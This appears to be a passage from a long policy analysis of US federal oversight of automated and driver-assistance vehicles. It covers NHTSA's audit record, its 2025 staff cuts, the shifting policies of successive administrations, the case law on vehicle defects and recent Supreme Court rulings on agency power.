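The power to stop a fleet quickly also depends on where the cars operate. Ahsan and colleagues list no grounds for the state to suspend a company's authorization in five of the ten jurisdictions they studied, including Georgia, where the Atlanta school-bus incident happened. Their list may be incomplete, since the California entry omits the safety grounds that the DMV used against Cruise. Texas can suspend an authorization for operation that endangers the public, but it must first give the company notice and a chance to correct the problem. Texas also bars local governments from regulating driverless vehicles, so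 Austin officials had to rely on citations, letters and a camera on each bus.

California's orders have affected service in other states, but only because the companies chose to extend them. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide two days after its suspension, and Waymo closed its freeway service in Arizona, Florida and Texas. Both had an important market and a reputation to protect in California. A company that operated only in Texas would have less reason to follow California's orders.

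The debate in Congress over preemption matters more in light of these cases. If the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 had passed and a court had read its limit on state bans to cover operating permits, California would have lost the power it used against Cruise and Waymo. The bill would not have given NHTSA an equivalent power.

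## Audits, staffing and policy changes under successive presidents

The Tesla, Cruise and Waymo cases drew far more press and congressional attention than most of NHTSA's work, so they may not show how the agency usually performs. Official auditors have examined its ordinary investigations several times since 2011. Other records show how many rules it has finished, how many people it employs, and which of its automation policies outlasted the president who introduced them.

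### The 2023 audit

The Office of Inspector General is the internal watchdog of the Department of Transportation (DOT), which includes NHTSA. Its audit *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) reviewed a random sample of 27 of the 69 investigations that NHTSA's defects office opened in 2018 and 2019. The auditors also chose eight of the 31 opened in 2021, all from early in the year so that there would be more work to review. They left out 2020 because the defects office introduced new procedures that year.

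The office aimed to finish a preliminary evaluation or a recall query within 120 days and an engineering analysis within a year. It missed these targets in 26 of the 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and in seven of the eight from 2021. Insurance Journal, which carried Reuters' story on the audit, gave only the 2018–2019 count. Combining the two counts would be misleading because the auditors chose the second group by hand.

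| Type of case | Target in days | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 | 488 | No cases |
| Audit query | None set; auditors used 120 | 1,053 | No cases |
| Defect petition | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |

The office probably improved less than the table suggests. Half of the 2021 cases were still open when the auditors did their analysis, and those cases had started more recently. Eleven of the 27 older cases were also still open, so the true averages for both groups are higher.

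The sampled cases concerned things like rusting fuel tanks, seat belts and a truck tailgate that opened on the move, and none involved automated driving. But NHTSA's investigations of Tesla were also slow by these targets. The preliminary evaluation of Autopilot took about 10 months and that of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility about 17, against a target of four months. The query into the Autopilot recall has apparently been open for more than 950 days.

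Staff told the auditors that the causes included limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow approval by managers, and manufacturers' requests for more time. Leadership also wanted time to word the rejection of petitions tactfully. In one case, managers agreed in April 2021 to give a manufacturer longer to answer questions but did not tell the investigator, and nobody drafted the memo recording the extension until October.

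A staff shortage can explain only part of this. The defects office grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet it kept opening about 17 preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses a year. Some of the new staff may have been handling complaints, which reached 75,267 in 2019. The auditors also found that investigators had to search several databases that could not exchange information, and that one set of databases the office had planned to use for six months stayed in use for nearly six years.

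Poor records made it harder to hold anyone accountable. Documents were missing from 22 of the 24 files from 2018 and 2019 that the auditors could check. Investigators decided for themselves whether to write down what happened in meetings with manufacturers. The office once chose not to open an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer could not remember discussing the problem and had done nothing.

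NHTSA replied that missing an internal deadline does not show its safety work is inadequate. It does not wait for a case to close before pressing for a recall, and it sometimes keeps a case open to check on a remedy. This is a fair objection to using the averages to measure how long drivers wait for a repair. Tesla, for instance, filed the Autopilot recall four months before NHTSA closed the investigation.

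The averages also exclude the time before an investigation opens. Staff were supposed to rate each potential defect by severity and frequency, then assign a priority score, but 74 of the 182 problems under review in September 2021 had no score. The auditors followed ten problems with the highest scores. More than eight months later, the office was still reviewing five of them, including three with the most serious risk rating, and had not opened an investigation. The average age of these problems was 771 days.

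Automation probably got more attention than most subjects. Officials told the auditors that a problem could count as "high interest" if it involved driver assistance, although the office had no written definition of the term. In one division, more than half of the problems staff opened for review between October 2021 and April 2022 concerned a single manufacturer whose cars had driver assistance. The office may therefore have worked faster on the Tesla and Waymo investigations than it does on less prominent defects.

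NHTSA accepted ten of the audit's twelve recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to adopt a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, saying this would limit its flexibility, but agreed to record the outcomes. Flexibility may well produce quicker recalls, but it leaves outsiders with no standard procedure to check the agency's decisions against when it accepts a remedy, such as Tesla's five changes to Autopilot.

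### What earlier auditors had found

Many of these problems were old. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Process Improvements Are Needed for Identifying and Addressing Vehicle Safety Defects* (2011) followed a 2009 crash in which a Lexus accelerated out of control and killed four people. Auditors found that NHTSA had followed its own procedures when it investigated Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, and that a NASA study generally supported NHTSA's conclusions. But they found that 23 or 24 of the 42 investigations they sampled were late (the audit's summary and body give different figures). Files lacked records of meetings with manufacturers, and the investigating office had no formal training program. It had never worked out how many people it needed or whether they had the skills to find faults in electronic systems.

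Investigations got much slower over the following decade. In the 2011 audit, preliminary evaluations took an average of 120 days and engineering analyses 321. In 2018 and 2019, preliminary evaluations took about five times as long on average, and engineering analyses about three times as long. Few of the cases in the 2023 audit sound unusually complex, though the later cases may have been harder than the earlier ones.

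The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examined a more serious failure. General Motors had sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting down the engine and disabling the airbags. NHTSA had received data as early as 2003 about the defect, which was linked to more than 110 deaths. In 2007, GM gave the agency a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible reason the airbags had not inflated in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA staff members reviewed the report, but neither noted the connection. Officials later said they had been unsure when the airbags were supposed to inflate.

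The auditors traced the failure to weak data and a lack of expertise. Screeners set aside about 90 percent of the roughly 330 complaints that arrived each day, and they had little or no training in the technology they covered. NHTSA also did not check whether manufacturers' early warning reports were complete. It could inspect their records but never had, and the head of the defects office said he relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer had left out about 1,700 claims of death or injury. NHTSA now at least compares crash reports with news stories and police records.

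NHTSA was slow to act on audit recommendations. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) told the Senate that the 2015 audit alone had made 17. NHTSA took until 2015 to finish a staffing assessment that auditors had requested in 2011. It also wrote a training plan but had not carried it out by the time of a follow-up audit (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016). Two years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2018) found that NHTSA had no adequate process for monitoring recalls of passenger vehicles. That finding is directly relevant to software, because the school-bus and Autopilot cases both depended on whether a remedy worked after the company had installed it.

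### Rules that Congress ordered

Congress can tell NHTSA to write a rule and set a deadline, but the agency often misses it. The highway laws of 2012, 2015 and 2021 ordered 57 rulemakings, and NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) shows the agency had finished 38 by December 2024. It had completed 17 of the 21 from 2012, 17 of the 25 from 2015, and four of the 11 from 2021. In March 2026, this was still the latest count in the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

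The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, drew up a shorter list and reached a worse result. It identified 22 rules that the 2012 and 2015 laws required, and found in April 2022 that NHTSA had finished six, all of them late.

In 2011, NHTSA proposed a rule on keyless cars left running in garages. Congress ordered one in 2021, and at the end of 2024 the agency was still researching how long an engine could safely idle. Congress caused some of the delays. The 2015 law required a tire pressure monitor that drivers could reset after changing or rotating the tires, but not in a way that hid an underinflated tire, and NHTSA was still working out how to do both. The 2021 law ordered a standard for lane-keeping technology, a form of driver assistance, and the agency had not yet settled on the tests.

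Another unfinished rule concerns companies' responsibility for the reports they submit in defect investigations. NHTSA gave it a low priority because the agency could already punish false reports and demand certified answers. That was a reasonable way to use limited time, but it shows how an agency with broad older powers can put off a rule that Congress asked for.

The pace did improve. NHTSA had counted 32 at the end of 2023 (NHTSA, 2024), and it finished six of the 57 in 2024. It also issued 37 final rules of all kinds over three years, which it credited partly to money from the 2021 law. More resources therefore seem to have helped with rules more clearly than with investigations.

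This record gives some support to the senators who in 2018 refused to limit state powers in return for future federal standards. A statutory deadline would not have guaranteed that those standards arrived on time, or at all.

### The staff cuts of 2025

NHTSA reportedly had 554 active employees in January 2026, down 30 percent from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other sources give slightly different totals. Burnett, in *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules*, reports a fall from 772 to 555, based on data the department sent to Congress. The Detroit News cites a budget document that put the workforce at 675 in 2023 and 805 in fiscal 2024. Part of the cut therefore reversed recent hiring, but the agency still ended up well below its 2023 size.

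Most of the departures came through programs that paid federal employees to leave. Sean Duffy, the Secretary of Transportation, said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). Whether that is accurate depends on what he meant by "cut" and "safety-critical", since paid resignations reduce staff just as firings do.

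The agency also lost staff to firings in February 2025, which it called "modest", according to Fortune (2025). Three of the seven people who oversaw automated vehicle safety lost their jobs, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025). One fired engineer said that very few people in the federal government had understood the technology well enough, and now almost none did. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, later said that the agency's Office of Automation had at one point been down to four people, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

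Elon Musk led the cost-cutting effort behind the February firings while NHTSA was investigating Tesla, and he had accused the agency of holding back self-driving technology. That is a serious conflict of interest, whatever the motive for any particular firing. Despite the cuts, NHTSA continued to investigate Tesla in 2025 and 2026, opening the inquiry into Full Self-Driving's traffic violations, upgrading the one on poor visibility, and beginning its audit of the Cybercab.

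It is harder to tell whether the cuts slowed this work. The query into Waymo's school-bus recall came late and several Tesla cases have run past the old targets, but the office also missed those targets while it was growing. The published totals do not separate the defects office from the rest of the agency. A new audit of cases opened since 2025 would help, especially if it did.

NHTSA's funding fell by less than its staffing. The administration asked for $1.6 billion for fiscal 2026, 6.8 percent less than the year before, and Congress provided $23 million less than requested. Leadership became more stable. NHTSA had gone without a Senate-confirmed administrator for much of the six years before mid-2023, and the Senate confirmed Jonathan Morrison in September 2025.

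### Voluntary guidance, 2016 to 2021

The first national policy on automated vehicles came in September 2016, near the end of the Obama administration. The Federal Automated Vehicles Policy was guidance, which, unlike a rule, does not bind companies. It asked developers to send NHTSA an assessment of their safety work in 15 areas, such as cybersecurity and how the car would behave after a failure. It also discussed new authority that Congress might give the agency, including the power to approve vehicles before sale.

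The Trump administration replaced it within a year. Automated Driving Systems 2.0, issued in September 2017, covered 12 areas and stated that companies did not have to submit anything or wait for NHTSA before testing. They could publish a safety self-assessment if they wished. Automated Vehicles 3.0 extended the policy to trucks and transit in 2018, and version 4.0 set out principles for the whole federal government in January 2020. The department published another plan in January 2021, days before Joe Biden took office.

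Guidance has some advantages over rules when engineers are still working out how to test a technology. NHTSA could publish it in months and revise it every year or two, and it gave companies a common list of subjects to consider. But a developer with a weak safety program could publish a promotional brochure, or nothing, without breaking any law. Each new version also reflected the priorities of the people in office, so companies had little reason to treat any version as permanent.

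The first Trump administration began one binding change. In March 2020, NHTSA proposed rewriting 11 safety standards that assumed manual controls, including rules on seats, door locks, side impacts and roof strength, as Insurance Journal's *Federal Auto Safety Agencies Face Scrutiny by Inspector General* (2020) reported. The Biden administration finished the rule on protecting occupants two years later. New presidents sometimes continue their predecessors' work, especially if it is technical and both parties can support it.

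### The reporting order and AV STEP

Under Biden, NHTSA largely gave up on general guidance and used its power to demand information instead. The 2021 reporting order was narrower than the guidance documents, since it did not cover how companies should design or test a vehicle. But companies had to obey it, and it produced crash data within months.

In its last weeks, the same administration also proposed a voluntary national program for vehicles with automated driving systems, called the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program, or AV STEP. Participating companies would have given NHTSA more data and had independent assessors review their safety processes. In return, they could have sought exemptions from standards written for human drivers through a new process. The congressional bills contained a similar trade, but NHTSA would have offered this one under existing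 law and only to companies that chose to join.

NHTSA published the formal proposal in January 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to office, and does not appear to have finalized it. The program might have been useful, but it was proposed so late that adopting it was left to the next administration. The agency had discussed outside assessment of safety cases for eight years without securing it for any fleet.

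Despite earlier accounts that it might scrap the reporting order, the new administration kept it but narrowed what companies had to report. By then, NHTSA's investigators were regularly using the companies' reports, which gave the agency a practical reason to defend them.

### Framework, rulemaking and strategy, 2025 to 2026

According to Foley & Lardner, the Automated Vehicle Framework of April 2025 had three principles: making current operations safe, removing unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enabling commercial deployment. Like the earlier guidance, it did not bind companies. Its practical effect came through separate decisions, including the new version of the reporting order and wider use of exemptions. In August 2025 NHTSA extended an exemption program to American-built vehicles, after previously limiting it to imports. The first exemption went to Zoox and covers all the purpose-built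 vehicles the company was then running on public roads, according to NHTSA (2026).

NHTSA also announced plans to adapt the standards for lights, windshield wipers, defrosters and gear shifts to vehicles without manual controls. It classed all of these plans as deregulatory but said they would keep the same level of safety. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that in June 2026 the agency proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Morrison told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by Claims Journal, that the change would keep requirements for how well a vehicle stops and remove those for its design. The agency wants to do the same for mirrors.

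There is a good case for these changes. A pedal that nobody can use does not make a robotaxi safer. A clear rule would also be better than letting each company decide which standards apply to it, as Tesla did with the Cybercab.

A standard for how well an automated vehicle drives would do more for safety, but it is at an earlier stage. In July, Morrison said NHTSA would first ask the public and industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them. The aim was to let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complied, which is close to the 1966 Act's requirement for objective terms. He hoped to finish before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

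That timetable looks tight. NHTSA took two and a half years to issue a final rule after Congress ordered a standard for automatic emergency braking, a far simpler technology that many cars already had. The agency is still researching how to test automated driving with simulation and virtual objects on a real track. It is also working on an independent trip recorder, which could reduce its reliance on companies' own data.

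NHTSA has already proposed relaxing a design requirement but has not yet proposed the competence standard, so companies may get relief first, as critics of the early bills in Congress feared. A finished standard could preempt state rules, which would move part of the dispute from Congress to the agency and the courts.

On September 3, 2026, the day Tesla began selling Cybercab rides, Duffy released a national strategy. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists four objectives: safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation, and coordination between states so that vehicles can cross borders easily. The safety objective includes the promised competence standards. The announcement accuses the Biden administration of years of "inaction", which overlooks the reporting order and the occupant rule. The criticism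 is partly justified for standards on driving itself, but no administration, including Trump's first, has issued one.

Morrison has also used informal pressure. In July he called on companies to stop their vehicles from getting in the way of first responders and said NHTSA would meet with developers about it. Such pressure is quick and may work with companies that want the agency's goodwill, but it does not create a duty that a later administrator could enforce.

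### The delay to the emergency braking rule

A formal safety standard ordered by Congress should be much harder to replace than guidance. Automatic emergency braking is a useful test case. In the 2021 highway law, Congress directed NHTSA to require the technology, which brakes when a driver has not reacted to a coming collision. The agency proposed a standard in June 2023 and finalized it in May 2024. New cars would have to brake automatically at speeds of up to 90 miles per hour and avoid other vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. Large manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply.

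On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date back to September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The change is not final, and NHTSA is taking comments for 60 days after formal publication, although it titled its announcement *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Morrison said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light.

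A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash, and owners of other systems have complained of this, so NHTSA is right to worry about making companies install unreliable systems. But the test results are weak evidence for a delay, because they come from cars built about four years before the deadline, and a demanding standard is meant to make manufacturers improve in the meantime. The agency has also asked for comments on whether core parts of the rule are practicable, which suggests it may consider changing more than the date.

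Even a standard required by statute, then, can be delayed for years before it protects anyone. But it is harder to cut back than the reporting order. To change it, NHTSA must publish its reasons, respond to objections and be ready to defend the result in court, and it cannot abolish the standard while the 2021 law requires one. The reporting order, however, has been producing information since 2021, while no carmaker has yet had to meet the braking standard.

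### What survived

| Instrument | Introduced under | Binding on companies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect investigations and recalls | 1966 Act | Yes | In regular use |
| General guidance, 2016 to 2021 | Obama and Trump | No | Later policies have replaced it |
| Occupant protection rule for automated vehicles | Proposed under Trump, finished under Biden | Yes | In force |
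| Reporting order | Biden | Yes, for named companies | In force but narrower; expires in April 2028 |
| Emergency braking standard | Biden, on orders from Congress | Yes, from 2029 | NHTSA has proposed a delay to 2031 |
| AV STEP | Biden | Only for companies that joined | Apparently never finished |
| 2025 framework and 2026 strategy | Trump | No | Current policy |
| Brake-pedal and competence rules | Trump | If finished | One proposed, one in preparation |

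The powers in the 1966 Act have been the most durable. Administrations of both parties have used them against large companies, and only Congress can repeal them. The reporting order draws on the same Act, which helps explain why it outlasted the guidance. But its survival is only modest evidence of durability, because the order has been through just one change of president and was weaker afterward.

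A power that remains in the statute can also go unused, as the authority to inspect manufacturers' records did for years. Staff cuts can have a similar effect across the agency, without the bill and recorded vote that Congress would need to take away a power such as ordering crash reports. If the only engineer who understands a company's perception software resigns, the company's legal duties stay the same, but NHTSA may have no one who knows which follow-up question to ask.

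The audits found that when the screener monitoring the General Motors airbag problem left NHTSA in 2008, nobody took over the task. They also found that an insurer's crash data disappeared when the division chief who held it died. In 2023, auditors were still finding case analyses on investigators' own computer drives, where colleagues could not read them. In 2025, more than a quarter of the agency's staff left.

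NHTSA could rebuild its staff more easily than it could regain a repealed power, since hiring requires money rather than a new statute. But people who understand automated driving are scarce and can work for the companies instead, and new investigators need time to learn the job. The workload is also growing. In 2026 the agency expected more than 9,000 initial crash reports a year under the reporting order, which its staff would have to read.

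## What courts allow agencies to do without a new law

Judges decide how far the powers in the 1966 Act reach, though only Congress can repeal them. A company can sue to block a new safety standard, and if it refuses to recall its cars, NHTSA has to prove its case in court. Over half a century, judges have made recalls much easier for the agency to defend than safety standards. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has also placed new limits on federal agencies in general.

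### Why NHTSA turned from rules to recalls

Congress expected NHTSA to work mainly by writing standards that pushed carmakers to develop safer technology, and added the recall power almost as an afterthought. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 history by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, describes how the courts helped reverse these priorities.

Between 1968 and 1978 NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules. The law let companies challenge a standard before anyone had tried to meet it, and judges wanted real-world evidence that the required technology was practicable. NHTSA could rarely supply such evidence for equipment that few cars had. It lost the cases over its two most ambitious rules, on antilock brakes and on "passive restraints" such as airbags. In the 1972 restraints case, a federal appeals court said the crash test was not objective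 enough.

That ruling left in place a device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned any requirement for it, although supporters thought it might save 10,000 lives a year. The same law strengthened recalls by making manufacturers pay for repairs. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. By the mid-1980s, NHTSA had largely stopped writing major rules.

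When NHTSA returned to rulemaking around the turn of the century, it mostly required technology that manufacturers were already installing. For example, 98 percent of the electronic stability control systems in use when it issued its 2007 standard met that standard.

Other scholars doubt that courts had so much influence. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that only about 2 percent of NHTSA's rules ended up in court, too few to have held the agency back. Mashaw and Harfst reply that lawsuits became rare because NHTSA had stopped issuing rules that companies wanted to fight. Their account fits the timing better, since NHTSA lost early and on its most important rules. But they also blame White House cost reviews, unenthusiastic appointees and a powerful House committee chairman, so friendlier judges might not have changed the outcome much.

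### When failures amount to a defect

The 1966 Act defines a defect as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". Because this definition is circular, judges had to work out what counts as a defect.

The leading case began in September 1968, when the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to the agency about an injury caused by a broken wheel on a General Motors pickup truck. GM had put the same type of wheel on about 200,000 trucks. The company argued that the wheels broke because owners overloaded their trucks, often with campers, and that a product is not defective if it fails only when people ignore the instructions. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever the cause.

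The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both definitions in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*. It held that a vehicle or part has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the company could reasonably have foreseen, but failures from ordinary age and wear do not count. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, the government does not have to explain why it failed. The company can still win by proving that owners abused the product in an extreme and unforeseeable way.

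In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1987), the federal trial court in Washington explained that a "significant" number only has to be more than trivial. It need not be large or make up a substantial share of the vehicles.

NHTSA can rely on *Wheels* in driver-assistance cases because a manufacturer can easily foresee that some people will stop watching the road. GM had sent owners letters about overloading, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that the letters did not replace a recall notice, partly because GM never admitted to a defect in them. A carmaker would therefore have trouble defending a weak attention check by pointing to a warning in the owner's manual.

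But the ruling did not end the case, because some owners had loaded their trucks so heavily that the appeals court wanted a trial on whether GM should have foreseen it. Even with a favorable legal test, NHTSA could not obtain a contested recall quickly. More than six years had already passed since Nader's letter.

### The case NHTSA lost

In the early 1980s, many drivers complained that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 "X-cars" locked too early during braking and made the cars spin. NHTSA opened an investigation in 1981 and later took GM to court. By early 1985, it was ready to classify more than 4,000 complaints as probable cases. GM won after 113 days of trial.

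The D.C. Circuit upheld that result in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988). A broken wheel is itself evidence of a defect in the wheel, but a car can skid because of the driver, the tires or the road. The government therefore had to show that these skids would not have happened without a defect. The two sides had tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars and found no braking fault unique to the X-cars.

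The complaints were also weaker evidence than their number suggested. NHTSA had given television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and an estimated 53 million people saw it. GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. In a sample of the complaints, 91 percent mentioned the publicity.

The judges ruled narrowly, accepting that NHTSA did not always have to find an engineering cause and that complaints alone might sometimes be enough. But the case shows how hard it can be to prove a defect when a human and a machine both contribute to a crash. NHTSA had already faced this problem with Ford transmissions that seemed to slip from park into reverse. It settled that investigation without a recall, despite claiming to have more than 23,000 reports. The same court upheld the settlement in 1982, partly because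 driver behavior would have made a defect hard to prove.

In the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA avoided much of this trouble by excluding crashes that another driver caused and comparing Autopilot with rival systems. If every company's attention checks had been equally weak, a recall would have been harder to justify. Mashaw and Harfst read the X-car ruling to mean that NHTSA must write a rule, rather than order a recall, to change something common to the whole industry.

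Robotaxis should be easier cases because there is no human driver to blame, and the vehicle usually records what happened. Mashaw and Harfst expected that as computers took over more driving decisions, more crashes would be evidence of faulty equipment. But another road user can still cause the crash, and a company can argue that its software made a reasonable choice in a bad situation.

### What makes a risk unreasonable

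A defect requires a recall only if it also poses an unreasonable safety risk. In *Wheels*, the court described this test as a commonsense balance between safety and cost. Manufacturers do not have to make tires that never wear out or wheels that can carry four times their rated load.

In *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a separate 1977 case, the D.C. Circuit considered a steering part that broke in Cadillacs. GM admitted the defect but said the part failed only in slow maneuvers such as parking. GM won at trial, but the majority on appeal decided that the government should have won without a trial, because a driver whose steering part broke lost control of the car. Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written *Wheels*, partly dissented. He wanted a new trial in which GM could try to show that the failures happened only when losing the steering was not dangerous.

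The X-car trial judge went into more detail, considering how severe the harm was, how often it happened compared with other cars, how much it would cost to reduce the risk, and whether doing so would make the cars less safe in other ways. Correcting the X-cars' rear brakes, for instance, would have made their front wheels lock earlier and lengthened their stopping distances.

This test could help robotaxi companies. Waymo might accept that its cars sometimes pass stopped school buses but argue that human drivers do so more often. A carmaker might argue that software that brakes more readily for pedestrians would also cause more rear-end collisions. But the test was only the trial judge's second reason for ruling against the government. The appeals court based its decision on the government's failure to prove a defect, so later courts do not have to use the test.

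NHTSA also has a good answer to the argument that robotaxis crash less than human drivers. The wheels case depended on whether GM's wheels failed in normal use, and nobody asked whether the trucks were safer overall than others. A robotaxi that crashes less than humans do can still have a particular fault that the company could fix at little cost.

### The 2016 software bulletin

In September 2016 NHTSA published an enforcement bulletin on how it would apply this case law to automated technology. It treated driving software as motor vehicle equipment, whether the software came with the car or in a later update. The agency reminded companies that it could establish a defect without identifying an engineering cause, and that a non-trivial number of failures could be enough. It also recommended practices for companies, but following them would not protect a company that broke the law.

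The bulletin extended the reasoning on foreseeable misuse to partly automated cars. NHTSA may consider a system an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not adequately account for the chance that they will be distracted when they need to take over. The agency made essentially this argument against Autopilot seven years later.

The bulletin has limited legal force because it was only guidance. If a company refuses a recall, the government has to prove a defect under the 1966 Act, as it did before 2016. Showing that the company ignored the bulletin is not enough. The D.C. Circuit similarly treated a NHTSA statement on regional recalls as an expression of policy rather than a rule in 2006. A bulletin would be much easier to challenge if NHTSA enforced it as binding.

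The wheel cases did not settle how their reasoning applies to software. Judges excused the government from explaining a failure when the part was meant to last for the life of the vehicle, but a company may replace its driving software every few weeks. It could argue that failures in an old version prove nothing about the new one. That argument seems weak unless the company can show that it has corrected the fault, since the same wrong turn can reappear in several versions. Nobody appears to have tested the argument in court, because companies have agreed to recall their software instead.

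### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, by 6 votes to 3. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to justify a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The majority thought Congress would not have left such a large decision to vague wording in an old law. It also noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to adopt similar policies.

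The age of a law does not settle whether an agency can apply it to a new technology. NHTSA regulates robotaxis under a 1966 statute while Congress keeps failing to pass a bill. Congress told the agency to regulate how vehicles perform, collect information from companies and deal with defects, and the agency still does these things when a computer is driving. Ordering a company to recall software that runs red lights is an ordinary use of the recall power, even though nobody in 1966 had this product in mind.

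The major questions doctrine would threaten a bigger change, such as an NHTSA requirement that no robotaxi operate until the agency had approved it. A court would probably strike that requirement down even without the doctrine, because the 1966 Act relies on self-certification and has no licensing system. In 2016, NHTSA itself discussed approval before sale as a step that would need new authority.

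A standard for competent driving falls between these cases. It could determine which companies survive, but it would still be a test of vehicle performance, which the Act authorizes. The doctrine may matter more for other agencies, since some would be regulating AI products used throughout the economy under laws that do not mention software.

### Agencies' interpretations of statutes

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they do not have to accept it. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" requirements.

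This affects NHTSA most where it applies old legal terms to new technology. The agency says that driving software is "motor vehicle equipment", and both the reporting order and its software recalls depend partly on that reading. The reading is sensible because the software controls the brakes and steering. The agency's authority would be less certain over a company that supplies only mapping data or remote assistants, like the worker in Michigan who told a Waymo car that a school bus did not have its signals on.

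The change matters less for defects because NHTSA's recall power never depended much on deference. In *Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit wrote its own definition of "defect" instead of deferring to the theory that the government's lawyers had put forward in court. In a contested recall, the government also has to prove the defect again before a judge, who does not presume that NHTSA got the facts right.

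NHTSA's audit of Tesla's Cybercab concerns the agency's own standards rather than a statute. Courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule, but only under strict conditions the Supreme Court set in 2019. NHTSA also has to give companies fair notice of what a rule requires. It lost a recall case against Chrysler in 1998 because the standard for seat belt anchorages did not make the test clear enough. Tesla could make a similar argument about standards that assume a driver is present.

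### Jury trials for civil penalties

The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings. The Seventh Amendment gives defendants a right to a jury in cases that resemble traditional lawsuits for money, including those in which the commission seeks civil penalties for fraud.

In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on June 4, 2026, the Court limited the effect of the ruling, which some lawyers had expected to undo enforcement across the government. The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T about $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. The justices upheld the procedure 8 to 1 because the fine was not binding. If AT&T had refused to pay, the government would have had to sue and prove its case to a jury (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. AT&T*, 2026).

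NHTSA's penalties are closer to the procedure the Court approved. If a company contests a vehicle-safety penalty, the government must go to court to collect it. In the wheels case, a judge, not the agency, ordered GM to pay $100,000. Recalls are even less vulnerable to this kind of challenge, because an order to repair cars resembles an injunction, and courts have historically issued injunctions without juries.

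The rulings may still change how companies bargain. The Congressional Research Service suggests that more of them may refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues. The Justice Department would then have to decide whether each case was worth bringing. NHTSA has usually collected penalties through settlements, as it did with Cruise. A company facing a large fine for late crash reports might now be slower to settle, especially if it thinks the Justice Department has other priorities.

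Lower courts have disagreed about how broadly *Jarkesy* applies. One vacated a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order against a tax company's advertising of "free" tax preparation, even though the order imposed no fine, according to Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit*. The article argues that such courts have applied *Jarkesy* too broadly, though its author works for an organization that represented supporters of the communications commission in the AT&T case. By June the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a case about the Labor Department's penalties against employers of foreign farmworkers, which could clarify when agencies may decide cases without a court.

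### The president's power to remove commissioners

Congress designed some agencies to be partly independent of the president. The law allowed the president to dismiss FTC commissioners, for instance, only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935 but struck it down on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The six-justice majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses that power. The FTC uses it when it writes rules, decides cases and sues companies. The same day, the Court upheld similar protections against dismissal for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. The three dissenters argued that the FTC ruling upset more than a century of practice and left lower courts to guess at its limits, according to the Congressional Research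 Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The ruling has little direct effect on NHTSA, because the agency belongs to a cabinet department and the president could already dismiss its administrator. It matters more for the FTC and any future regulator, because Congress probably can no longer create a commission with power over automated vehicles or AI and protect its members from dismissal. Congress can still impose procedures, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present for a decision.

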